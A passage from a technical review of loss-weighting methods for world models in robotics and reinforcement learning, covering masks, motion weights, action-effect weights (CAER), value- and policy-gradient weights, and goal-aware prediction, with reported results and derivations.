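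In robot tests with a new tablecloth, success fell from 67.5% to 27.5%, although the tablecloth had never been part of the target. (π0 fell from 38.8% to 13.8%.) Success fell to 56.3% under dimmer or brighter light and to 42.5% with objects in new colours. Omitting the background from the target removes the reward for predicting it, but the network still receives it in the camera images, and the second stage of training has no mask loss to discourage its use.

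*Mask2Real-WM* (2026), a world model for robot hands, closes that route by giving its motion predictor only past masks and actions. A second network then turns the predicted masks back into realistic images. As long as the masks stay accurate, a new tablecloth can't affect the predicted motion. But the predictor also can't use anything else the masks leave out. An unmarked surface under the hand would be missing from its input, just as the ground was missing from the cheetah's target.

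## Letting movement and the effects of actions set the weights

A mask omits anything that people didn't think to mark. A program can instead detect motion without labels, by measuring which parts of a video change from frame to frame. In robot work, motion also looks like a reasonable guide to relevance, since the arm and the things it touches move while the table and walls stay still. *Adapting Video Models for Robot Control via Motion-guided Asymmetric Prediction* (2026) weights moving regions more heavily for this reason, and adds that still regions may contain a lot of detail, such as the texture of a tabletop, that matters less for control.

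Still patches are also easy to predict. *MotiF* (Wang, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) shows a video in which 97% of the pixels stay the same and only 3% move meaningfully. A model that repeats the first frame gets nearly all of that video right, so it can reach a low loss without learning how anything moves.

### From frame differences to a motion map

Shah, Crandall and colleagues (2024), in *MV2MAE*, use one of the simplest motion weights. They hide 70% of the patches in a video, train a network to fill them in, and then use the network to recognise human actions. For each patch $i$ they measure the size $d_i$ of the difference between frames, and they turn these sizes into weights with a softmax:

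$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{d_j/T}}.$$

The weights sum to 1, so multiplying them by the number of patches gives them a mean of 1. The temperature $T$ sets how much more weight moving patches get. At a temperature of 60, a patch whose difference is 60 units larger than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and at a temperature of 20 it gets 20 times. Accuracy was highest at 60 and fell to 82.46% with equal weights. This test is favourable to motion weights because the network has to recognise the movement itself.

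Frame differences give a moving car the same weight whether or not the model predicts it well. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Vista*, a world model for driving, base the weight on the model's mistakes about motion. They take the change between two predicted frames, subtract the change between the two real frames, and square the result. A well-predicted moving car then gets little weight, while a parked car gets a lot if the model wrongly predicts that it will drive off. In their sample frames, the car ahead moves off normally with this loss and stays frozen without it, but the main text reports no numbers for this ablation. A likely weakness is that randomly fluttering leaves keep a high weight, because training can't make them predictable.

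Wang and colleagues use optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. Their model animates a still picture according to a written instruction. If $f_i$ is the strength of the flow at patch $i$, they compute

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{100(0.05 - f_i)}}, \qquad w_i = 1 + \lambda\, m_i^2,$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The 1 in the weight is the ordinary loss, and the rest comes from a second loss that multiplies each error by $m_i$ before squaring it. For example, suppose a fixed camera watches a robot's gripper close slowly beside an open window.

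| Patch | Flow $f_i$ | $m_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Scaled to mean one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Gripper | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Curtain in the breeze | 0.10 | 0.993 | 1.99 | 1.41 |

The curtain gets the most weight, and the gripper ends up below average.

No patch can get more than twice the weight of a still one. In the video where 3% of the pixels move, that raises their share of the total weight to at most 5.8%. Even this seems to have helped. Human judges preferred the resulting videos to those of the same model without the motion loss in 63.1% of comparisons, mostly because the objects moved better and followed the instruction. They also preferred them in 61.9% of comparisons with a model whose heatmap was inverted, so that the extra weight fell on still regions. So the benefit depends on where the extra weight goes, not just on having a larger loss.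 The percentages are noisy, though. Judges preferred setting $\lambda$ to 1 over setting it to 0.5 in 66.6% of comparisons, which is more often than they preferred it over having no motion loss at all.

### Motion weights in a driving model

Those experiments evaluated videos or action recognition. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Forecasting to Planning*, also evaluated driving plans. Their Policy World Model turns each camera frame into 28 discrete tokens, predicts the tokens of future frames, and then plans a path. Up to half of the tokens stay the same from one frame to the next, which pushed the model towards predicting that nothing changes. Their dynamic focal loss weights each token by 1 if it changes and by $\beta$ if it doesn't.

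They varied $\beta$ on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. In the table, the video distance measures how far the statistics of predicted and real video differ, and the path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. Lower is better in every column.

| $\beta$ | Video distance | Path error (metres) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.07 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
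| 0.4 | 67.13 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 71.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 96.99 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 93.83 | 1.27 | 0.27 |

Equal weights ($\beta = 1$) and extra weight on unchanged tokens ($\beta = 2$) both gave clearly worse plans. At $\beta = 0.1$ the video was the most realistic, with the lowest video distance, but the plans were worse than at 0.4. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to frame prediction before it has finished learning to plan. The collision rates are so low that the differences among the top three rows may reflect only a few cases.

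On NAVSIM, a harder driving benchmark, the planning score rose from 80.7 without the focal loss to 88.1 with it in both training stages. This is the best evidence here that motion weights can help an agent act. But the drives in nuScenes are recordings, so a bad plan never changes the model's next input.

### Measuring change inside the model

Running a separate optical-flow program over the training videos takes time. Wang and colleagues report processing 2.1 videos per second on one GPU, or about five and a half days for their million videos. *Latent Temporal Discrepancy as Motion Prior* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by measuring change in the compressed representation that the video generator already uses. For each patch of each frame, $D$ is the average size of the change from the previous frame and to the next one, and the weight is $1 + \ln(e + D)$. This measure also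 picks up flames and other things that change without travelling, which optical flow handles badly.

The logarithm keeps the weights close together. A perfectly still patch has a weight of 2, and $D$ has to reach about 17.4 for the weight to double to 4.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on 3,860 clips, with and without these weights. The weights raised the overall quality score on the benchmark VBench from 83.52 to 85.11 and the score for the amount of motion from 61.1 to 68.1. The original model had scored 70.8 for motion, so the weights mostly restored motion that fine-tuning had removed. On a second set of prompts, chosen to test motion, the weighted model scored 78.1 for the amount of motion, compared with 33.3 for the original model, but the score for visual appeal fell from 65.0 to 55.3.

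Measuring change in a compressed representation can also miss small objects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DyMoDreamer* that if the representation misses a one-pixel ball in two frames, the difference between the encoded frames misses it too. They therefore compare the original pixels.

Other recent robot models use variants of this idea. *FlowWAM* (2026) trains a model to predict optical flow alongside ordinary video and gives moving regions more weight. *Decoupling Intention from Trajectory* (2026) goes further with an option that gives the model the true content of every unchanged patch, so that it predicts only the changed ones.

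### Still objects and moving cameras

Weighting pixels by motion can neglect things that matter to the task but rarely move. If a traffic light stays red for 40 seconds and the camera takes ten frames per second, the light changes in one frame out of about 400. A parked car may not move at all, but a driver still has to steer around it. In the Atari game Gopher, the player protects carrots that stay where they are. Zhang and colleagues mention this game as the reason their agent keeps an ordinary code for the whole image in addition to a separate code built from the moving pixels.

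The harm from a low weight depends on the kind of model. A video generator that receives the previous frame can copy the red light from it, so the model needs little training to reproduce the light. Dreamer has to encode the light in a narrow latent state, and a low weight can remove the last bits that store it, even with a weight floor. Most of the good results above come from models that can copy from the previous frame, so they may not carry over to compact world models.

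Moving cameras cause the opposite problem. If the camera shakes enough to push the flow far above 0.05 everywhere, every patch in Wang and colleagues' method gets a weight of 2, which after scaling is the same as weighting them equally. Driving is harder still, because a car ahead that keeps the same speed and distance hardly moves in the picture while the hedges beside the road rush past. Motion weights then favour the hedges, even though the car might suddenly brake. One could subtract an estimate of the camera's movement, but the curtain in the earlier example would still get more weight than the gripper.

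Some tests have the same bias. Wang and colleagues note that scores based on optical flow tend to favour camera and background motion. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) weights its evaluation error by motion, so motion-weighted training is almost certain to look better on it.

### Weighting by what the action changes

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply to this objection in *CAER* (causal action effect reweighting) by weighting patches by the effect of the agent's action instead of by motion. A patch gets more weight if knowing the action changes the model's prediction for it, so a gripper that moves on command gets a high weight and a shaking background doesn't.

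The method works with video models that learn to recover a clip from a noisy version of it. At each training step, the program mixes a compressed recording half and half with random noise. The model then makes two predictions from this same noisy clip, one with the recorded action and one with the action blanked out. If $S_i$ is the size of the difference between the two predictions at patch $i$, its weight is

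$$\rho_i = \frac{S_i}{\text{average of } S \text{ over the clip}}.$$

These weights are mean-one by construction. The model then takes an ordinary training step in which $\rho_i$ multiplies the error on patch $i$.

Fang and colleagues also blank the action in a random 10% of training examples and give every patch in them a weight of 1. This teaches the model to predict without an action, which it has to do for the comparison to make sense. It also acts as a weight floor, because a patch's average weight over many steps is $0.9\,\rho_i + 0.1$. Suppose that the three patches from the earlier example have these effect sizes:

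| Patch | Effect $S_i$ | Weight $\rho_i$ | Average weight with blanked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| Gripper | 1.05 | 2.625 | 2.46 |
| Curtain in the breeze | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The order of the gripper and the curtain has reversed.

However, the floor leaves a gap when the model wrongly predicts that a cup stays put whatever the gripper does. The two predictions then agree at the cup, so the cup gets almost no weight in the examples that could teach the model what the gripper does to it. The blanked examples do give the cup a weight of 1, but they leave out the action, so they can only help indirectly, by training parameters that both kinds of prediction share.

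The method needs no labels or outside vision model, but it requires two extra predictions per step. These add roughly 60% to the computation, by the usual rule of thumb that computing gradients takes about twice as much computation as making a prediction.

### When the weights speed up learning

Fang and colleagues derive a condition under which a mean-one weight map beats equal weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the error on patch $i$, let $N$ be the number of patches, and let $J$ be the average error over only those patches whose future depends on the action. Define the usefulness of patch $i$ as

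$$a_i = \nabla J \cdot g_i.$$

This measures how much a small training step that reduces the error on patch $i$ also reduces $J$.

A weighted step of size $\eta$ moves the model's parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i w_i g_i$. To first order, it therefore reduces $J$ by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i w_i a_i$. An equally weighted step reduces $J$ by $\eta\,\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the average usefulness. Because the weights average 1, the advantage of the weighted step is

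$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i w_i a_i - \eta\,\bar a = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, a).$$

So the weights help if patches with more weight also tend to be more useful. This condition applies to any mean-one map, so we can use it to compare the two methods on the example. If the usefulness is 1 for the gripper and 0.1 for the wall and the curtain, a step with equal weights reduces $J$ by 0.40 times the step size. The action-effect weights reduce it by 0.89 times the step size, and the optical-flow weights by 0.37, slightly less than equal weights do.

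The covariance should usually be positive for action-effect weights, because an action-dependent patch that the model still predicts badly contributes directly to $J$, while a background patch affects $J$ only through shared parameters, which may help or hurt. But the effect map measures how much a prediction depends on the action, and that stays large after the model has learned to predict the gripper well. Gripper patches therefore keep their high weights even when further training on them would help little.

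The derivation also assumes that the action-dependent patches are the ones the task needs, which critics of the method would dispute. $J$ counts only errors on those patches, so a positive covariance shows that the model learns them faster, but not that the task needs them.

### Weights that come from the future

The program computes the effect map from a noisy copy of the real future, so the best prediction can lean towards futures with higher weights, as it did earlier for the ball that might land in any of ten places. Fang and colleagues express the shift exactly. For a target $x$ and an average weight $\bar\rho$, both of which vary with what the model can't foresee,

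$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar\rho, x)}{E[\bar\rho]}.$$

For that ball, the shift is the rise in predicted brightness from 0.1 to about 0.53.

Several features of CAER should keep the shift small. The two predictions share the same noise, so whatever they have in common cancels. The map records only the size of their difference, not its direction. Blanking 10% of examples keeps the denominator from falling below 0.1. Fang and colleagues don't measure how large the shift is.

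The noisy copy may also hide some of the action's effect. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) warns that a prediction made from a noisy copy of the true future can match it whether or not the model uses the action. If the noisy clip still shows roughly where the gripper went, the action adds little to the prediction, and the gripper's weight falls. With more noise the action matters more, but objects become harder for the model to locate.

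### Four matched comparisons

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the same five-billion-parameter video model twice on each of four tasks, once with equal weights and once with CAER. Both runs had the same starting point, data and number of steps. LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated robot tasks. In the camera control task, the model generates the view along a given camera path, and in PoseAnything it animates a subject from a series of poses. Higher scores are better.

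| Task | Benchmark | Equal weights | CAER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control | iWorld-Bench | 0.6412 | 0.6614 |
| LIBERO | WorldArena | 57.66 | 61.79 |
| RoboTwin | WorldArena | 62.35 | 63.13 |
| PoseAnything | VBench | 0.7422 | 0.7746 |

CAER has the higher overall score in all four comparisons, but it did worse on many of the measures that make up those scores. On RoboTwin, trajectory accuracy fell from 0.278 to 0.261 and photometric consistency from 0.123 to 0.099, with smaller falls in instruction following and semantic alignment. These declines are awkward for a method meant to make the model follow actions more faithfully. Three of the six camera control measures also fell, one from 0.621 to 0.547. On PoseAnything, background consistency, motion smoothness and visual appeal fell slightly. LIBERO had the largest overall gain and almost no losses, and its trajectory accuracy rose from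 0.811 to 0.848.

Part of the RoboTwin gain comes from "dynamic degree", which *WorldArena* (2026) computes from the fastest-moving 5% of pixels. A video with more motion scores higher on this measure, whether or not the motion should be there. CAER raised the dynamic degree score from 0.467 to 0.527. If the overall score is a simple average of its 15 measures, as it seems to be from the numbers, this increase accounts for about half of the 0.78-point gain. Dynamic degree accounts for very little of the gain on LIBERO.

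The choice of settings is a bigger concern. Fang and colleagues tested five other settings on RoboTwin and camera control. Three blanked the action in 5%, 15% or 20% of examples instead of 10%, and two computed the effect map with less or more noise. Nine of the ten scores are below those of equal weights. With 20% blanking, for example, CAER scored 61.40 on RoboTwin and 0.5470 on camera control. So on these two tasks CAER beats equal weights only near its default settings, and if the researchers used these scores to choose the defaults, the gains are probably too high. The results on LIBERO and PoseAnything are better evidence, because the reported tuning didn't use them.

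Fang and colleagues tracked scores on RoboTwin and camera control during training. Equal weights were often ahead early on, but CAER usually overtook them later as their scores levelled off. They attribute the early lead to the large amount of easy background, which a model trained with equal weights learns quickly. The effect map is also less informative early on, because it depends on a model that hasn't yet learned what actions do. This suggests that CAER is a poor choice for short training runs. CAER's late lead is encouraging even though it uses more computation, since training with equal weights had levelled off and would probably gain little from the same extra computation.

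The tables don't report the spread in results across repeated runs. All four comparisons score videos, and none tests whether a robot does its job better when it uses the model.

A related method has some evidence of that kind. *Learning What Actions Change* adds small random changes to a robot's actions while it records data, and adds a loss that makes the generated videos respond to those changes as the real ones do. On a real robot arm, the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and in reality rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Choosing actions with the improved models raised task success by up to 8.3%. The method doesn't change the pixel weights, so these results support the aim of learning action effects more than CAER's way of doing so.

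### The oncoming car

When a car is waiting to turn across a lane of traffic, whether it is safe to turn depends on the approaching car, even though nothing the waiting car does will change where the other car is two seconds from now. Fang and colleagues write that a patch unaffected by the action carries "no action-conditional risk", however much it moves. That is true in their sense, since knowing the action wouldn't improve the prediction of that patch. But to choose between turning and waiting, the agent has to predict the approaching car as well as the effects of its own actions.

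With a fixed camera, the approaching car would have an effect size near zero and an average weight near the floor of 0.1, just like the curtain. If the camera is on the waiting car, turning that car shifts the whole picture, so the approaching car gets some weight, but so do the hedges behind it. Pong has a similar problem. The player's paddle responds to every action, but the player can't affect the ball's path until the paddle hits it. Action-effect weights would therefore favour the paddle over the incoming ball, which Lu and colleagues found disappearing from DreamerV3's generated games.

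Delayed effects are also easy to miss. The clips in three of the four comparisons were 17 frames long. If the robot presses a switch and a lamp comes on after the clip ends, the effect map does not include the lamp.

Sometimes an object that the agent doesn't influence gets a high weight because the action helps to predict it. In recordings of human drivers, braking often goes with a red light. If the light is hard to make out in the noisy clip, knowing that the driver braked makes red more likely, so the two predictions differ at the light. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison measures what an action helps to predict, which can differ from what it causes. Here the error favours something relevant, but a model that learns this link may also predict that braking turns lights red. The random changes in *Learning What Actions Change* avoid this problem because they can't depend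 on the state of the traffic light. They don't help with the approaching car, because it doesn't respond to the agent's actions, random or not.

Combining the two kinds of weights would make the approaching car count in the loss again, because it moves. It would do the same for the curtain, which also moves independently of the agent. A driver would respond to the car and not to the curtain, but neither kind of weight captures that difference. A parked car seen from a fixed camera gets a low weight from both until a collision moves it.

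## Letting the agent's own policy, values or goal set the weights

A part of the scene can also be considered relevant if changing it would change what the agent does or how well it can expect to do. The waiting driver might decide not to turn if the oncoming car were ten metres closer, but moving the curtain ten centimetres to the left wouldn't change the decision. An agent that learns from rewards already has the networks needed for this test. Its policy chooses an action from the current state, and its value function estimates the total future reward from there. Differentiating either network shows how strongly its output depends on each input, so the test doesn't require anyone to mark objects or the objects to move.

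### From value errors to weights

*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea in VaGraM, a method for agents that receive a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, instead of images. The agent learns its values partly from states that the model predicts. If the true next state is $s'$ and the model predicts $\hat{s}$, the agent learns from $V(\hat{s})$ instead of $V(s')$. A prediction error that leaves the value unchanged does no harm to this learning, however large the error is.

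For small errors, a first-order expansion gives the change in value. Let $e_i$ be the error in feature $i$ and let $g_i$ be the gradient, the rate at which the value changes with that feature at the true next state. Then

$$V(\hat{s}) - V(s') \approx \sum_i g_i e_i.$$

If the loss is the square of this sum, errors in different features can cancel. Suppose the state has two features, the distance to the approaching car and the position of the curtain. The estimated value changes by 3 per unit of distance and, because the value function is imperfect, by 0.5 per unit of curtain position. If the model's errors are 1 in distance and −6 in curtain position, the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, so the loss is zero although both predictions are wrong. The loss is also zero along a whole line of other wrong predictions, most of which are too far from the truth for the expansion to hold.

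Voelcker and colleagues avoid this with an upper bound. For $n$ features,

$$\Big(\sum_i g_i e_i\Big)^2 \le n \sum_i g_i^2 e_i^2.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted loss with weights $w_i = g_i^2$, apart from the constant $n$. If none of the gradients is zero, the loss is zero only for a perfect prediction.

| Error in distance | Error in curtain | Equal weights | Squared change in value | VaGraM (without $n$) |
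|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −6 | 37 | 0 | 18 |

The distance gets 36 times the weight of the curtain. If the two features vary equally, the earlier bit-allocation rule gives the distance about 2.6 more bits.

The derivation assumes that the prediction lands close to the true next state, which is unrealistic when the future depends on chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that related losses, which compare values directly, can then favour a wrong model over a correct one. Suppose the approaching car is equally likely to stop, which has a value of 1, or to keep going, which has a value of 0. A correct model samples both outcomes, and its sample differs from the real outcome half the time, so its expected squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts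 some in-between state with a value of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25, although that state never occurs. The paper's correction subtracts the variance of the values that the model samples. Both models then score 0.25, so the corrected loss favours neither.

### Small models and useless inputs

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With a full-sized network (four layers of 200 units), VaGraM and an ordinary loss did equally well. With two or three layers of 64 units, the model trained with the ordinary loss quickly lost performance, and the smallest one couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly. VaGraM performed almost as well as before. This is what the capacity argument predicts, and it is clearer evidence than most of the image experiments provide.

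Another test of VaGraM gave the robot extra, useless numbers that changed according to complicated rules of their own. Adding five of these to its observations made little difference to either VaGraM or the ordinary loss. With 15, VaGraM did much better than the ordinary loss. With 20, neither could stabilise the robot consistently, because the value function hadn't seen enough data to tell the useful inputs from the useless ones. VaGraM's weights depend on the value function, so they get worse when many distractors make that function harder to learn too.

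On two other simulated robots, VaGraM matched the ordinary loss, but it was unstable on a third, the four-legged Ant, where the gradients varied sharply from one data point to the next. These are corrected results, since a bug had affected the first published version. Normalising the value network fixed the problem on Ant but hurt performance on the other two robots.

### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

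Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, extended the idea to images using DreamerV3, differentiating the policy instead of the value function. They reasoned that an agent's value may depend mostly on simple cues, such as whether it has flipped over, while its choice of action may depend on subtler ones, such as the distance between a leg and the ground.

The program first adds up the components of the policy's average action to get one number, $a$. It then computes the size of the gradient $|\partial a/\partial x_i|$ for every pixel and caps the most extreme 1% of values. Such gradients are noisy from pixel to pixel, so the program divides the image into objects with a segmentation model, Segment Anything, and gives each pixel the average gradient of its object. Finally, it scales the map to a mean of one, giving $W'_i$, and mixes it with uniform weights:

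$$w_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1.$$

Suppose the policy responds only to the four-pixel ball in the earlier 4,096-pixel image. Scaling gives the ball's pixels a weight of 1,024, and mixing reduces this to about 922. Every other pixel gets the floor of 0.1. A drawback of summing the action components is that a pixel that makes one leg push harder and another push equally less gets no weight.

A second component changes what the encoder learns without changing any pixel weights. A small network learns to predict the agent's previous action from the encoded image, and the encoder is trained to make this prediction fail. The dynamics part of Dreamer already receives the previous action as input, so encoding it from the image as well would waste capacity. Hutson and colleagues took the idea from biology, where animals use a copy of their own motor commands to cancel the sensations their movements cause.

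### A background that depends on the agent's actions

Hutson and colleagues tested the method with backgrounds that are complicated but useless for the task. They made 2,500 pictures, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The time within the episode (625 values) and the agent's previous action (sorted into four ranges) determine which picture appears behind the robot, so a model that learns this rule can predict every background exactly.

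The test is hard for the action-effect weights of the previous section because the agent's actions change the background. A map of what the actions affect would highlight the background, even though the agent doesn't need it.

Dreamer reproduced the backgrounds very well, but often blurred the robot or replaced it with background. When Hutson and colleagues chose from the same pictures at random at each step, Dreamer learned the task. This fits Dreamer's penalty on encoding unexpected detail, which stays large for random pictures but becomes almost zero for pictures the model has learned to predict. However, learning the rule that determines the pictures uses up the network's capacity.

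The table shows average returns and standard deviations over three runs. The third column gives the best result among DreamerPro, TIA and Denoised MDP, three other world models designed to resist distractions. Denoised MDP extends TIA by also separating out what the agent can control. DrQv2 learns to act directly from images, without a world model.

| Background and task | DreamerV3 | Best of three others | Policy-shaped prediction | DrQv2 |
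|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, Cheetah Run | 158 ± 46 | 200 ± 204 | 383 ± 24 | 565 ± 36 |
| Predictable, Hopper Stand | 5 ± 4 | 4 ± 1 | 128 ± 216 | 210 ± 354 |
| Unaltered, Cheetah Run | 521 ± 136 | 908 ± 2 | 712 ± 32 | 736 ± 17 |
| Unaltered, Hopper Stand | 867 ± 16 | 898 ± 14 | 866 ± 54 | 753 ± 207 |
| Driving video, Cheetah Run | 244 ± 81 | 549 ± 239 | 409 ± 125 | 364 ± 61 |
| Driving video, Hopper Stand | 174 ± 161 | 562 ± 103 | 418 ± 119 | 781 ± 110 |

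On the cheetah with predictable backgrounds, policy-shaped prediction more than doubled Dreamer's return. The method's average return of 128 on the hopper comes from one successful run, with a return of 377.5, and two failures. That is still better than the other world models, which failed in all 12 runs. When the background showed driving videos unrelated to the agent's actions, the method beat Dreamer but not the best of the other three world models.

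The weights make a reconstruction model more selective, but on both tasks with predictable backgrounds it still had a lower average than DrQv2, which reconstructs nothing. DrQv2's image encoder learns only what helps it choose actions, so it isn't trained to store the background.

### What the weights contributed

Hutson and colleagues removed parts of the method on Cheetah Run, again with three runs each.

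| Gradient used for weights | Averaged within objects | Action head | Unaltered background | Predictable background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | Yes | 712 ± 32 | 383 ± 24 |
| Policy | Yes | No | 654 ± 44 | 231 ± 59 |
| Policy | No | Yes | 742 ± 80 | 188 ± 9 |
| None | No | Yes | 674 ± 51 | 324 ± 2 |
| Policy | No | No | 418 ± 53 | 379 ± 47 |
| Value | No | No | 382 ± 65 | 446 ± 127 |
| None | No | No | 521 ± 136 | 158 ± 46 |

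Without reweighting the reconstruction loss, the action head scores 324, compared with 383 for the full method. That is about three quarters of the full method's improvement over Dreamer. The head also slows training much less. Plain Dreamer trained at 19.0 frames per second, compared with 17.1 with the head and 5.0 with the full method. Most of the full method's slowdown comes from the policy gradients, which Hutson and colleagues think they could compute far more efficiently.

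The weights can still be useful, since raw policy weights without the head score 379, almost the same as the full method. But the parts interact in ways that are hard to explain. With predictable backgrounds, raw weights and the head together do worse than either alone. Averaging within objects raises the score from 188 to 383 when the head is present, but lowers it from 379 to 231 when it is absent. With three runs per row, it is hard to know which of these patterns would hold in a larger experiment.

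The value gradient had the highest average score with predictable backgrounds, which doesn't support the argument for using the policy instead. Its scores also varied the most between runs, and it had the lowest score on the unaltered task.

Both kinds of raw gradient did worse than no weighting when the background never changed. Hutson and colleagues think such gradients can be misleading. A policy that has only seen one background has never had to learn to ignore changes in it, so altering a background pixel gives the network an unfamiliar input and may change its output a lot. The gradient correctly measures the policy's sensitivity to that pixel, but the pixel contains nothing the policy needs. Averaging over objects should help because it spreads a few large gradients over the whole background. Without the action head, it raised the unaltered score from 418 to 654.

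The averaging depends on the segmentation. Splitting the cheetah into several pieces did no harm, but a smaller segmentation model, SAM2-tiny, often failed to separate the hopper's platform from the black-and-white driving video behind it. The return on that task fell from 418 to 187, and a larger version of the same model raised it to 465. As with the ground under the cheetah, the agent performed worse when the weights missed the surface it pushes against.

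### When a poor policy sets the weights

At the start of training, the policy acts almost at random, so its gradients provide little information about which pixels matter for the task. Poor weights can then produce a poor world model, and a policy trained in that model may remain poor.

This loop can also keep the model from ever learning a useful feature, because the policy sees only the latent state. If the latent state leaves out the ball, changing the ball's pixels can't change the action, so their gradient is zero however useful the ball would be. The earlier model with a single latent number can store either the room's light or the ball. If it stores the ball and the policy uses it, the ball's pixels get a weight of 922 and the rest get 0.1, so the model keeps the ball. If it stores the light, the ball's pixels get 0.1 and the rest get about 1. The ball then has about a tenth of the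 background's weight, when it needs about ten times that weight to displace the light. Both outcomes sustain themselves, and which one occurs depends on where training starts.

The uniform share can break this loop if the model has spare capacity. With two latent numbers, even a weight of 0.1 is enough for the model to eventually store the ball. The policy can then start using it, which raises the ball's weight. Without the uniform share, the ball's weight would stay at zero.

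Hutson and colleagues compared training with and without the uniform share, using three runs each. The agent with the uniform share improved faster at the beginning, which they take as evidence that the share keeps the agent from getting stuck with neither a good policy nor a good model. The result supports this for the early phase. It is weaker evidence about small objects that the policy has never used, because the cheetah fills much of the image and is hard to leave out completely. They also found that the weight maps became more concentrated on the agent's body during training, as one would expect if the policy and the weights improve together.

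Voelcker, Liao and colleagues had the same problem with value weights. To reduce it, they trained the value function only on real experience at first, then raised the share of model-generated data to 95% over the first 40,000 steps. The value function's initial training therefore doesn't depend on the model whose loss weights it sets. They also capped unusually large gradients.

A model shaped by one policy may also lack what the next task needs. To test this, Hutson and colleagues trained a two-legged walker to run in front of the predictable backgrounds, then after a million steps rewarded it for standing instead. It adapted quickly in three runs. In another test, they waited a million steps and then changed the rule that selects the backgrounds, and the agent again adapted quickly, in two runs. These results are encouraging, but the changes were easy, since running and standing depend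 on the same body and ground. A new task that depended on an object the old policy ignored would be a harder test.

### Hiding parts of the image from a fixed controller

The loop disappears if the controller is already trained and stays fixed, as in *Action-Guided Reachability*, which aims to check whether a camera-based controller is safe. No formula describes what a camera will show in each physical state, so the method trains a decoder to generate the image from the state, then analyses the controller and decoder together.

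The weights come from covering parts of each training image with a blank patch, as described earlier. A pixel's score is the average change in the controller's action over all the patches that cover it. After rescaling the scores in each image to run from 0 to 1, the program sets

$$w_i = w_{\text{low}} + (w_{\text{high}} - w_{\text{low}})\,\psi_i,$$

where $\psi_i$ is the rescaled score. The low weight acts as a floor if it is above zero.

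Hiding a region and taking a gradient can produce different weights. Suppose a controller is already braking at full force because a car is close ahead. Slightly changing one pixel of that car doesn't affect the action, so the gradient is near zero. Blanking out the whole car may make the controller release the brake, so hiding gives the car a high weight. However, the controller may react to the blank patch simply because it is unfamiliar.

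The training also includes a second loss, which penalises the difference between the controller's action on the real image and its action on the generated one. The results suggest that this loss matters more than the weights for some tasks. In a test where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the decoder trained with the weights alone had an image error about 21 times lower than a conditional generative adversarial network, a common kind of image generator. Yet the controller's average action error fell only from 0.311 to 0.248. Adding the second loss cut it to 0.018. There was no comparison with a decoder trained on equal weights, so it is unknown how much the weights themselves contribute.

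Weighting the second loss too heavily causes a different failure. Raising its coefficient from 1 to 100 left the actions about as accurate but made the image error much larger, and the model "fits the given controller rather than the camera". This may be acceptable for checking one particular controller, because a controller that overlooks a pedestrian should also overlook the pedestrian in the model. It would be harmful for training a better controller, since the model would give the pedestrian little weight for the same reason the old controller did.

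### Predicting the difference from a goal

A goal image can also indicate what matters, without relying on a policy. If a robot is given a picture of a table with one block moved, it should probably attend to whatever differs between the current view and the picture. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) trains a model whose encoder receives the current image and the goal image, and whose decoder predicts the goal image minus the future frame. Anything that looks the same in the goal image and the future frame cancels to zero. In the terms used earlier for masks, this method changes the target and needs no explicit weights.

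The training data need no labels or rewards. The robot moves at random, and the last frame of each recorded sequence serves as the goal for the frames before it.

Nair and colleagues support the approach with a theorem about where errors matter. Suppose a planner considers many action sequences and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Let $c_1$ be the true cost of the best sequence and $c_i$ the true cost of another. The choice will be within $\epsilon$ of the best if the error in the best sequence's predicted cost is below $\epsilon$, and the error for every sequence that is worse by more than $\epsilon$ is below

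$$(c_i - c_1) - \epsilon.$$

If the best cost is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the model's cost estimate can be off by up to 8.5 for a sequence with a cost of 10, but only by up to 0.5 for one with a cost of 2. So the model has to be accurate for good plans but can make large errors on terrible ones. In a simple navigation task, noise in the predictions for the best tenth of plans did a lot of harm, while noise for the worst plans did almost none.

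Their goal-aware model distributes its errors in roughly this way. In a simulation of a robot arm and three blocks, they compared the models' predictions for 1,000 random action sequences. The goal-aware model had the highest average image error across all the sequences but by far the lowest on the 10 best. When they used the models to plan the robot's actions, the goal-aware one succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than the alternatives on three of four tasks.

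On recordings of real robots, a variant that received the goal but predicted ordinary frames was as accurate as the model that predicted the difference image. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from giving the model the goal, regardless of which kind of image it predicts.

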